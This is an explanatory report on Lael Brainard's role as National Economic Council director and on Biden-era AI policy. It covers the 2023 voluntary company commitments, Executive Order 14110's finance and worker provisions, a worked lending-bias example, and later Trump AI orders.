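# Lael Brainard as National Economic Council director and the 2023 US AI executive order

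## Brainard's office and the July 2023 voluntary commitments

Lael Brainard is an American economist who directed the White House National Economic Council (NEC) from February 21, 2023 to January 20, 2025. During that time, President Joe Biden's administration set much of its policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading AI companies, issued Executive Order 14110 ("the order") on October 30, 2023, and started planning for AI data centers. Brainard attended several of the meetings on AI. Her contribution is harder to establish, because the White House usually published who attended a meeting but rarely who said or drafted what.

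Brainard joined the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in June 2014. She became vice chair in May 2022 and resigned on February 18, 2023, three days before she started at the White House. The board committees she chaired as a governor included those on financial stability and on consumer and community affairs. She had been the Treasury's under secretary for international affairs from 2010 to 2013, and deputy director of the NEC under President Bill Clinton.

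Clinton created the NEC by executive order in January 1993. Its director coordinates economic policymaking among the departments and the economic advice that reaches the president, checks that policies fit the president's goals, and monitors how agencies carry them out. The office has a staff of about 25 and no regulatory power. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, can write rules that bind banks, examine them, and penalize violations. An NEC director who wants banks to explain loan refusals based on AI models has to persuade an agency with the legal authority to require it, or persuade the president to direct one. Independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission are harder to influence, since the Biden White House encouraged them to act on AI but did not direct them.

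AI was one of many subjects the NEC handled. *The White House*, a Center for American Progress chapter on the legal powers the executive branch could use on AI, lists the NEC among many White House offices whose work touches the technology. It ranks the Office of Management and Budget among the most critical of them because that office implements the president's policies and reviews new regulations.

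As NEC director, Brainard also chaired the White House Competition Council, which coordinates agencies' efforts to make markets more competitive. In 2023 she used it to promote measures to curb "junk fees" and lower the price of hearing aids. Like the NEC, the council does not prosecute antitrust cases, which are the responsibility of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. But chairing it gave Brainard a clear reason to take up one AI question, the concentration of the industry in a few firms, and the White House (2024) reported that she convened a meeting on it in January 2024.

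### Who led AI policy in the White House

In mid-2023 the office of Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff and a former NEC director (2014 to 2017), led the work on AI. In *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future*, Boak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Zients' office was developing a set of federal actions on AI and that top officials met about it two to three times a week. An official quoted in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), a digest of press coverage, also described Zients as in charge of the process.

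Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, managed the White House's work on AI, according to Diamond's CNN article *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (2023). Tech Policy Press' contributor biography, *Bruce Reed*, also credits him with overseeing national AI policy. Reed chaired the White House AI Council, which the executive order created to coordinate the agencies. He convened it on January 29, 2024 to review what the agencies had done in their first 90 days, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Announces Key AI Actions Following October Executive Order* (2024).

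Arati Prabhakar directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Levy's WIRED profile, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024), opens with Prabhakar carrying a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show Biden what the new AI systems could do. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, covered security, judging by his title. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, is the least documented of these officials. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* dates Buchanan's arrival in the administration to around early 2021, but the CNN and Associated Press stories on the 2023 process do not mention Buchanan.

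Only part of the division of labor is documented: Zients oversaw the work, Reed managed it, and Prabhakar briefed the president on the technology. Judging by her title, it is reasonable to guess that Brainard handled jobs, competition and finance, but no official described the arrangement that way during the talks with the companies.

### The meeting of May 4, 2023

The talks began at the White House on May 4, 2023, ten weeks after Brainard took office. Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met with four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Boak reported that Biden dropped by and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger."

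In its summary of the meeting the White House gave three topics of discussion:

- how companies could be more transparent about their AI systems with policymakers, the public and others;
- how to evaluate, verify and validate that the systems are safe, secure and effective;
- how to secure them against malicious actors and attacks.

Brainard is on the participant list as director of the NEC, one of ten officials, along with Zients, Reed, Prabhakar, Sullivan and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The summary contains no remark by her and reports the other officials' views only collectively. It mentions jobs among the risks of AI that Biden and Harris raised, along with safety, privacy and civil rights. None of the three topics, though, was economic. The chief executives promised little that day beyond continuing to talk, and the White House later held a meeting on cybersecurity at their request.

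### What the companies promised

By early June, the White House and the companies had moved from discussion to negotiation. Zients said on the podcast Pod Save America that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now." According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023), the effort was motivated partly by a worry that ordinary regulation would move too slowly for the technology. Diamond described several months of back-and-forth between the companies and the White House, which also asked safety and ethics experts outside the industry for advice.

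On July 21, 2023, Biden announced that seven companies had signed the voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. Their scope is narrower than the announcement suggested, because those that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the then-current industry frontier. The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so those commitments did not cover models already on the market.

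On safety, the companies promised to red-team every major public release of new models in scope, with their own staff and outside experts attacking each system to find out how it fails or how someone could misuse it. Testers were to look for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; cyberattacks; control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and to join or set up a forum for common safety standards.

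The security promises concern theft and flaws. To prevent theft, companies would protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to run a model. They would limit access to staff who need it, store the weights securely and run a program to detect insider threats. To find flaws that remain after testing, companies would reward outsiders who report them, through bounties, contests or prizes, or would add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs.

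The four commitments under the heading of trust vary widely in precision. The one on provenance is fairly exact. Companies would develop watermarks or other markers for audio and visual content, but not text, from their new systems, along with tools for checking whether a given system had produced a clip or an image. The commitment on public reporting is also specific. Companies would publish a report on each significant new model in scope, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial test results. The commitment on societal risks is much looser, since companies "commit generally" to measures such as empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children. Finally, companies agreed to support the use of advanced AI against problems like cancer and climate change, and to support training that helps students and workers benefit from AI.

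That clause on training is the only one that deals directly with workers' economic prospects. The commitments do not cover competition among AI companies, lending, or other financial services.

Outsiders can check only some of these commitments. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, opened a bounty program or released a tool that recognizes its own images. Red-teaming is partly visible because the companies also promised to disclose their testing procedures in their public reports, though a description of a test is weak evidence of how thorough it was. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how companies protect model weights, detect insider threats or exchange information privately. The promises on research and on society's challenges are hard to check because a company can nearly always point to something it has done, and the text doesn't specify how much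 is enough.

Eight more companies signed on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House changed the scope of their commitments to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company behind the frontier could have kept releasing models without the commitments applying to any of them. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the number of signatories to 16.

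No public record has emerged of Brainard negotiating or announcing the commitments. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the transcript of the July announcement, Biden mentions no member of the administration except Harris. Smith (2023), in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, passed on the official attendance list, but it covers only the seven company executives, so it is unclear from the list whether Brainard was in the room. For the September event, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names Raimondo and Zients as hosts, along with unnamed "senior administration officials." Zients and Reed were the officials who explained the commitments to the press. Brainard may well have joined some of the weekly meetings on AI, since press reports on them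 do not list the attendees. Her documented connection to the commitments is her attendance at the May meeting that led to them. More than a year later, the White House (2024) again recorded her attendance, listing her among the officials at a roundtable on AI data centers.

### The criticism and the administration's reply

Reporters immediately noticed that the main weakness was enforcement. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) pointed out that some commitments call for third-party oversight without specifying who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. White House officials conceded to Diamond that they had no mechanism to enforce the promises and that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised. James Steyer, who heads the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the companies to social media companies, which in Steyer's view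 had offered "a lot of lip service" and then put profits first.

The administration largely agreed that promises were not enough. The administration's text calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations," and the companies intended to keep them in force until regulations covering substantially the same issues arrived. Reed called them "a bridge to where we need to go" and suggested that a government regulator might one day take over the outside testing. In an interview for Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients said that the government needed legislation to hire experts, gain the authority to hold companies accountable and make the measures last. He sounded tougher in an NPR story carried by WOUB, an Ohio public broadcaster, saying that the White House would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments. That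 is hard to reconcile with the admission to CNN, and the Axios interview is probably the better guide, because in it he explained which powers the government still lacked.

Some outside experts accepted the argument on similar terms. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) acknowledged that they were easy to call "too weak, too vague, and too late," especially with the European Union about to pass a binding law, but defended them.

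### Whether the companies kept their promises

In the most thorough test of the commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by December 31, 2024, three weeks before Brainard left office. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For instance, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions, asking whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

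Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording. This gives some support to the complaint about vagueness, and suggests that companies have a lot of room to decide for themselves what they promised.

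The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
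| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests of every risk on the list |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies published nothing that earned a point |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
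| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Half the companies make no audio or image models and could pass without doing anything |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand AI |

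The two figures for model weights, both from Wang and colleagues, differ because Palantir scores zero on this commitment in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Which score is used changes the overall average by less than one percentage point, so the main result holds with either.

A company received no point where it had published no evidence, whether or not it had done the work, so the 53 percent score does not mean that the companies broke about half of their promises. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had mostly not agreed to publish evidence, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reasons to keep the details to itself. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of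 some abuse.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, ranked in the top six, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fit the promises better. The only item on which all 16 companies reported publicly was their models' capabilities, which they have a strong commercial reason to advertise. On this evidence, the commitments seem to have recorded what the leading companies were already willing to do more than they caused new behavior, but this is a judgment because there is no comparison from before July 2023.

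The researchers recommend that future agreements set precise goals, include different promises for different kinds of company, and have each signatory publish a report, perhaps six months after signing. None of this would have required a new law. The White House could have asked for such reports in 2023 but did not include them in the text. This weakens the defense that the commitments were as strong as voluntary ones could be.

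Biden signed the executive order three months after the July announcement. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day Brainard left the White House, but nobody revoked the voluntary commitments.

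## Brainard's part in Executive Order 14110 and its provisions on finance

The text of Executive Order 14110, which appears in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions Brainard's post in four places, always by its formal title, Assistant to the President for Economic Policy:

- Section 12 gives the NEC director a seat on the White House AI Council, alongside 27 other named officials and the chair, Bruce Reed. Members could send someone in their place.
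- Under section 11(a), the secretary of state had to coordinate with her and others on AI diplomacy outside military and intelligence matters. Part of that work was to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those the US companies had made in July.
- Under section 9(a)(iii), the Office of Management and Budget had to consult her before asking the public how to improve privacy impact assessments, the reviews agencies carry out when they handle personal data.
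- Under section 10.2(a), that office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had 45 days to decide which AI specialists the government most needed to hire, again in consultation with her.

Four provisions of the order name Brainard's post, and another official leads the work in each. Her post is not mentioned in the sections on safety guidelines (4.1), reports from AI developers (4.2), immigration (5.1) or research (5.2). Nor is it mentioned in those on finance, workers and competition, the subjects closest to the NEC's work. The national security adviser is named in about ten provisions and shared responsibility with Reed for preparing a presidential memorandum on AI and national security.

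The NEC may still have had more than a marginal role. Executive orders mostly assign tasks to departments with the legal authority to carry them out, which the NEC lacks. The text is therefore good evidence of who had to implement the order, but not of who wrote it.

### The NEC's part in the drafting

The best evidence on the drafting concerns Elizabeth Kelly, who worked on financial regulation and technology policy at the NEC under Brainard. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Kelly to run the new US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* calls Kelly a driving force behind the domestic parts of the order and credits her with leading efforts on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. In the release, Brainard calls Kelly "a key contributor to the design and implementation" of the order.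 According to the Associated Press' *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute*, the department also said Kelly played an integral role in drafting it. An administration official told TIME that Kelly was involved from the beginning.

The administration made all of these statements on the occasion of a promotion, so they may overstate the colleague's work. But they agree with one another and fit the order's text. Privacy was one of Kelly's subjects, and the privacy inquiry is one of the few tasks on which the order required consultation with the NEC. It seems likely that Brainard's staff shaped the economic provisions. She probably approved their work, but no public account describes her writing or editing any part of the order.

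### Why the order directs some agencies and only encourages others

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has granted that power by law. Section 4.2 used one such law, the Defense Production Act, to require developers to report on their most powerful models, including how they protected the weights and what red-team tests had found. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

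Most of the order is less forceful, setting deadlines for officials to write a report, issue guidance or consider a rule. Section 13 makes the whole order subject to existing law and available funds, and states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. For example, an applicant refused a loan could not have used the order to sue a regulator for ignoring it.

The difference between "shall" and "is encouraged to" comes from section 3(a), which defines "agency" to exclude the independent regulatory agencies listed in a federal statute. That list includes the Federal Reserve, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress gave many such agencies some independence from the president, typically through fixed terms and limits on dismissal, and presidents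 had generally avoided giving them direct orders. The wording probably reflects caution as much as law. After Supreme Court decisions in 2020 and 2021, Biden could dismiss the heads of the CFPB and the housing finance agency at will, but the order still only encourages those agencies to act.

This particularly limited the finance provisions because independent agencies supervise most lenders. The order required only two of the tasks below, a Treasury report and guidance from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

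### What the finance provisions produced

Section 4.3(a)(ii) gave the treasury secretary 150 days to publish best practices for managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks at financial institutions. The Treasury Department's *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report* (2024) is dated March 27, one day before the deadline. According to the law firm Mintz's *Treasury Department Warns Financial Institutions to Prepare for AI-Age Fraud* (2024), the Treasury's main recommendation was that institutions manage AI risks in line with existing laws and supervisory guidance. The Treasury also wanted a common AI vocabulary, a federal risk framework that deals more explicitly with finance, more research on explainability, and action on gaps in staffing and skills.

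The report was not binding on banks, so revoking the order did not relieve them of any legal duty. The Treasury Department has continued the work under Secretary Scott Bessent, promoting a joint project in which regulators and financial executives develop practical tools for managing the same kind of risk.

**Bias in lending and appraisals.** Section 7.3(b) encouraged the heads of the CFPB and the housing finance agency to consider making the firms they regulate check their underwriting models, which help decide who gets a loan, for disparities affecting protected groups. It also covered automated appraisals. In the summer of 2024, six federal regulators adopted a rule requiring quality controls on automated home valuations, including controls for compliance with nondiscrimination law, effective October 1, 2025. Congress had called for that rule in 2010 and the regulators had proposed it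 in June 2023, before Biden issued the order, so the order deserves little credit for the rule and revoking it did not undo the rule. The regulators did not adopt a matching rule for underwriting models.

**Tenant screening and advertising.** Section 7.3(c) gave HUD 180 days to explain how the law applies to landlords' use of criminal, eviction and credit records to screen tenants, and to digital platforms whose algorithms help decide who sees ads for housing or credit. The CFPB's participation was again optional. HUD's two guidance documents are dated April 29, 2024, the first working day after the deadline. They interpreted the Fair Housing Act without adding to it. HUD appears to have withdrawn both in 2025, though the act still applies to landlords and platforms.

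Section 8(a) is the broadest of the order's provisions on finance and the hardest to trace. It encouraged all independent regulators to consider using their full powers against fraud, discrimination, privacy threats and other risks from AI, including risks to financial stability. They could write new rules or clarify existing ones, especially on a firm's duty to vet and monitor the AI services it buys and its ability to explain the models it uses.

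Section 8(a) sets no deadline and requires no document, and regulators had already done some of what it suggests. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued joint guidance on outside vendors. The CFPB told lenders in 2022, and again in September 2023, that using a complex model does not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. In December 2023 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the treasury secretary, listed AI as a vulnerability for the first time, but nothing shows that section 8(a) caused this. The section lapsed with the order, but the regulators' rules and guidance have separate legal bases.

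### An example of a bias check

Suppose a lender's AI model approves 60 percent of applications from group A and 42 percent from group B, a ratio of 0.70. The order sets no minimum ratio. Analysts often borrow one from employment law, where a ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign, but a low ratio is only a reason to investigate and doesn't establish discrimination.

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 18-point gap is about eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 50 in each group, the gap would be 1.8 times its standard error, and the same ratio would be much weaker evidence.

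The groups' finances may also differ. Say the lender sorts applications into strong and weak by debt and payment history, and approves 80 percent of the strong ones and 30 percent of the weak ones in both groups:

| | Strong applications | Weak applications | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Group B | 192 of 240 | 228 of 760 | 420 of 1,000 |

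Here the lender treats similar applications alike, and the whole gap comes from the mix of applicants. This does not settle the matter, because the sorting may rest on data that act as a proxy for race or sex. Brainard (2021), in *Supporting Responsible Use of AI and Equitable Outcomes in Financial Services*, gave the example of a health care model that used patients' past medical spending to predict their future needs. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the model wrongly rated the Black patients as healthier.

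A thorough check would therefore test whether each input predicts repayment, and whether another model could do about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. If dropping one input raised group B's approval rate to 50 percent without changing group A's rate or the number of defaults, the ratio would rise to 0.83, and the lender would need a good reason to keep the old model. Federal regulators are less likely to press lenders on this in 2026 than when Biden signed the order. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning a policy's unequal effects rather than its intent.

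Each refused applicant must also get an explanation. Brainard (2018), in *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?*, traced this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The lender must give the main reasons for that refusal, such as too much debt relative to income, and cannot just report that the model produced a low score. If it relied on a credit report, it must also identify the company that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors. It does not have to disclose the approval rates of the two groups, so an applicant could get an accurate notice and never learn about the 0.70 ratio. A lender can meet the explanation requirement but fail a bias check, or the reverse.

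### Her Federal Reserve speeches on AI

Brainard gave both speeches as a Federal Reserve governor, in November 2018 and January 2021. In 2018 she argued that regulators should begin with the rules they already had. She cited guidance that qualified people who did not build a bank's model should challenge it. She also cited guidance on vendors, because the vast majority of supervised banks would have to depend on outside companies for AI tools. She warned that even the creators of some algorithms cannot easily explain a given result.

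In the 2021 speech, Brainard also discussed how a bank might explain a model. Developers can see how much weight an "interpretable" model gives each piece of data, but with an opaque model they can only change the inputs and see how the outputs change. A lender might find, for example, that lowering an applicant's debt turns a refusal into an approval, and so report debt as the reason for the refusal. Brainard cautioned that such explanations may not be accurate, since they rest on the model's behavior and not its underlying logic. This is a serious problem for refusal notices because a lender could give an applicant the wrong reason in good faith.

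Like the speeches, section 8(a) relies on existing rules, addresses purchased AI and emphasizes explainability. Brainard also anticipated section 7.3(c) in 2021, when she remarked that advertising algorithms can combine people's schooling, likes and browsing habits in ways that indicate race or gender. In both speeches, however, she made the need for explanation depend on the use, a distinction that section 8(a) does not draw. She accepted that tools against fraud may have to be somewhat opaque, and in 2021 she said that banks could tolerate more opacity in a model used only to question another model's results. Section 8(a) also includes financial stability among its concerns, a subject the speeches barely discuss.

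Section 8(a) was consistent with views Brainard had held for years, but the resemblance does not show that she wrote it, because others had the same ideas. She cited a 2016 report by the National Science and Technology Council and a later Treasury report for the principle of starting from existing rules. Kelly or an agency lawyer could have written the provision without reading either speech.

### The revocation and later federal policy

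Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office. On January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. His main complaint was that Biden had overburdened the industry. He repeated it in his order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), where he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers and researchers. The complaint has some merit when applied to section 4.2, which placed duties on developers, but much less when applied to the finance provisions, which produced mostly advice.

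Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), builds on Executive Order 14179 and directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Security concerns then brought the administration back to testing frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was markedly good at finding software flaws. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model. Trump canceled the signing of an AI order on May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead, and signed a version of it without ceremony on June 2. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes the main change as a cut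 in the review period from 90 days to 30.

Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Section 4.2 of Biden's order was compulsory, used computing power as its initial threshold, and covered biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking.

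The June order gives the Treasury a larger role than Biden's order did. The Treasury helps design the framework and leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The June order is also meant to give community banks better access to security tools. But cybersecurity is the only finance topic it shares with Biden's order, and it has nothing on bias in lending, tenant screening or explainability.

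Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but told O'Brien's news agency that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled." Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but worried that the National Security Agency's discretion would let the government punish companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

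On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," and technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

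The administration finalized the June order's testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

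## The order's provisions on workers and competition

Section 6 of the order, on workers, set three tasks due within 180 days, by April 27, 2024. The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers had to report to the president on AI's effects on the labor market. According to the text in the Federal Register, the secretary of labor had to report on how agencies could support workers displaced by AI and publish principles for employers. The council, which Jared Bernstein led, is a White House economic research office separate from the NEC.

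### Which workers the economists considered vulnerable

Bernstein's council released its annual economic report, which included a chapter on AI, on March 21, 2024, according to the White House's *The 2024 Economic Report of the President* (2024). That was five weeks before the deadline. The Council of Economic Advisers published the full method in July, in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

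The economists started with O*NET, a Labor Department database that rates how important each of 41 work activities is to an occupation. Following an earlier Pew Research Center study, they classed 16 of these activities as highly exposed to AI. They converted the ratings to standard deviations from the average across occupations. An occupation's exposure score is its average rating for the 16 exposed activities minus its average for the other 25.

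Suppose the exposed activities in a clerical job average 0.5 on this scale and the others 0.2, so the job's score is 0.3. The economists called an occupation highly exposed if it ranked in the top quarter, which required a score of about 0.25, so this job would qualify. By this test, 20 percent of US employment was in highly exposed occupations.

High exposure isn't necessarily bad for a worker, since AI can help with a task as well as take it over. The economists therefore added a second measure, the difficulty at which people in each occupation perform the 16 exposed activities. They assumed that difficult work costs more to automate fully and that employers would therefore tend to use AI there as an aid. They classed workers with high exposure and below-median difficulty as "potentially AI-vulnerable." Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI* reported that this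 group made up about 10 percent of the workforce. Axios' headline, *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden* (2024), omitted "potentially."

About 90 percent of workers in architecture and engineering were highly exposed, but only 4 percent were potentially vulnerable under the second measure. Vulnerable workers were concentrated in office support and transportation, and included bookkeeping clerks and proofreaders. They were disproportionately women and people without a bachelor's degree, and most often earned lower-middle wages. Many rural areas had high shares of vulnerable workers but not especially high exposure, so a program that sent aid to the places using the most AI would miss many of the people it was meant to help.

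The Council of Economic Advisers also looked for signs that AI was already eliminating jobs, and found little evidence of it. Employment in the vulnerable occupations had grown more slowly than in the other exposed ones for nearly two decades, but most of that period came before generative AI, and older computer technology could explain the slower growth. The economists also compared each industry's job growth in 2023 with its trend from 2007 to 2019. Industries with more workers in vulnerable occupations had done only slightly worse relative to their trends. If employers had been replacing many people with AI, the difference should have been larger.

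The figures of 10 and 20 percent depend heavily on the cutoff the economists chose, because there is no natural gap in exposure scores between exposed and unexposed jobs. The broad comparisons between groups are more reliable, since they largely held when the economists tried other cutoffs. The method can't predict total employment or the timing of any losses. It also can't account for jobs that don't exist yet, and the economists cited an estimate that about 60 percent of work is done under job titles unknown in 1940.

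The most doubtful part is the assumption that difficult work protects workers from AI. The economists cited a study of call centers in which AI raised productivity most among the least experienced and least skilled workers, which suggests that some people in easier jobs could gain. They also noted that employers save more by automating highly paid work. AI systems have become much better at complex tasks since 2024, so difficulty probably protects workers less now than the economists assumed.

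The economists concluded that programs for vulnerable workers should take account of occupation. The Labor Department's report was about how to design such programs.

### The missing report on displaced workers

The order required the secretary of labor to report on whether existing programs, including unemployment insurance and federally funded job training, could cope with disruption from AI. The secretary also had to identify ways, including new legislation, to strengthen that support and expand training for AI-related jobs.

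On April 29, 2024, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) that agencies had completed every 180-day action on schedule. But its account of the actions for workers does not mention this report, and the Labor Department does not appear to have published it. The order required the secretary only to submit the report to the president. In July the Council of Economic Advisers wrote that the department "continues to review" its assistance programs, which suggests that at least some of the work was unfinished.

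The public therefore has no findings or cost estimates from the order's only report directly about helping people who lose their jobs. This is a serious gap because Congress would have had to fund any large expansion of aid and could have used the analysis.

### The principles for employers

The administration announced eight Labor Department principles on May 16, 2024, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Unveils Critical Steps to Protect Workers*. The department published the specific steps for employers that the order had also requested, called "best practices," on October 16, according to the employment lawyers Wang, Kelley and Young in *DOL Issues Guidance on AI and Worker Well-Being Best Practices*. The April claim that everything was on schedule was generous, since the order required the department to publish the principles by the deadline, not just develop them.

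The department drew on public listening sessions and on advice from unions, employers, researchers and AI developers. Its main principle, which the Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* calls the "North Star," is that workers should have genuine input into the AI systems used in their workplaces. The other seven cover:

- ethical development of AI systems;
- governance and human oversight;
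- transparency toward workers and job seekers;
- labor and employment rights;
- using AI to improve jobs;
- support for workers whose jobs change;
- limits on collecting and using workers' data.

Some of the best practices are fairly demanding. Under them, developers should commission independent audits of systems that significantly affect workers and publish the results, and employers should bargain in good faith with unions over AI and electronic monitoring. The Council of Economic Advisers found that only 9 percent of highly exposed workers belonged to a union, so the bargaining advice would reach relatively few of them.

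The document is not binding. The Department of Labor states that an employer can commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices, so a company could advertise its commitment without changing anything.

The order required agency heads to consider encouraging federal programs to adopt the principles, which could give the principles more force. In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies were starting to turn the practices into requirements for employers that receive federal money, where the law allowed. Its October 2024 summary of the order's first year lists the principles among the achievements for workers but lists no such requirement.

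### Pay for monitored workers and hiring by contractors

Some employers use software to track when people are working, and it may miss work that leaves no trace on a computer. Section 6(b)(iii) told the secretary of labor to issue guidance making clear that employers must still pay for all hours worked, as defined by the Fair Labor Standards Act and other laws. The Labor Department issued the guidance in April 2024.

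Suppose an employee is on duty for 40 hours at $20 an hour, but the software counts only 34 active hours. During the other six, the employee reads printed documents, talks to colleagues and waits for assignments. An employer who pays by the software's count pays $680 instead of $800. The six hours are still working time, because the employee was working or had to stay available. An hour when the employee was completely free to leave and do something else might not count.

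The employee might have trouble recovering the $120 under federal law alone. The act guarantees a minimum wage, currently $7.25 an hour, and overtime pay after 40 hours a week. Since $680 for 40 hours is still $17 an hour, many federal courts would find no violation, and the employee would have to rely on state law or the employment contract. The federal claim is much stronger if the software counts 40 hours and misses another six, because those six are overtime and the employer owes $30 for each, or $180 in total.

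Section 7.3(a) gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring. The department released a guide in half that time, in April 2024, with answers about contractors' legal duties and examples of good practice. One of its main points was that a contractor remains responsible for discrimination even if it bought the hiring software from another company.

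This guidance had more legal backing than the principles did. Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965, already barred contractors from discriminating, and the Labor Department could investigate those contractors.

### Competition in AI

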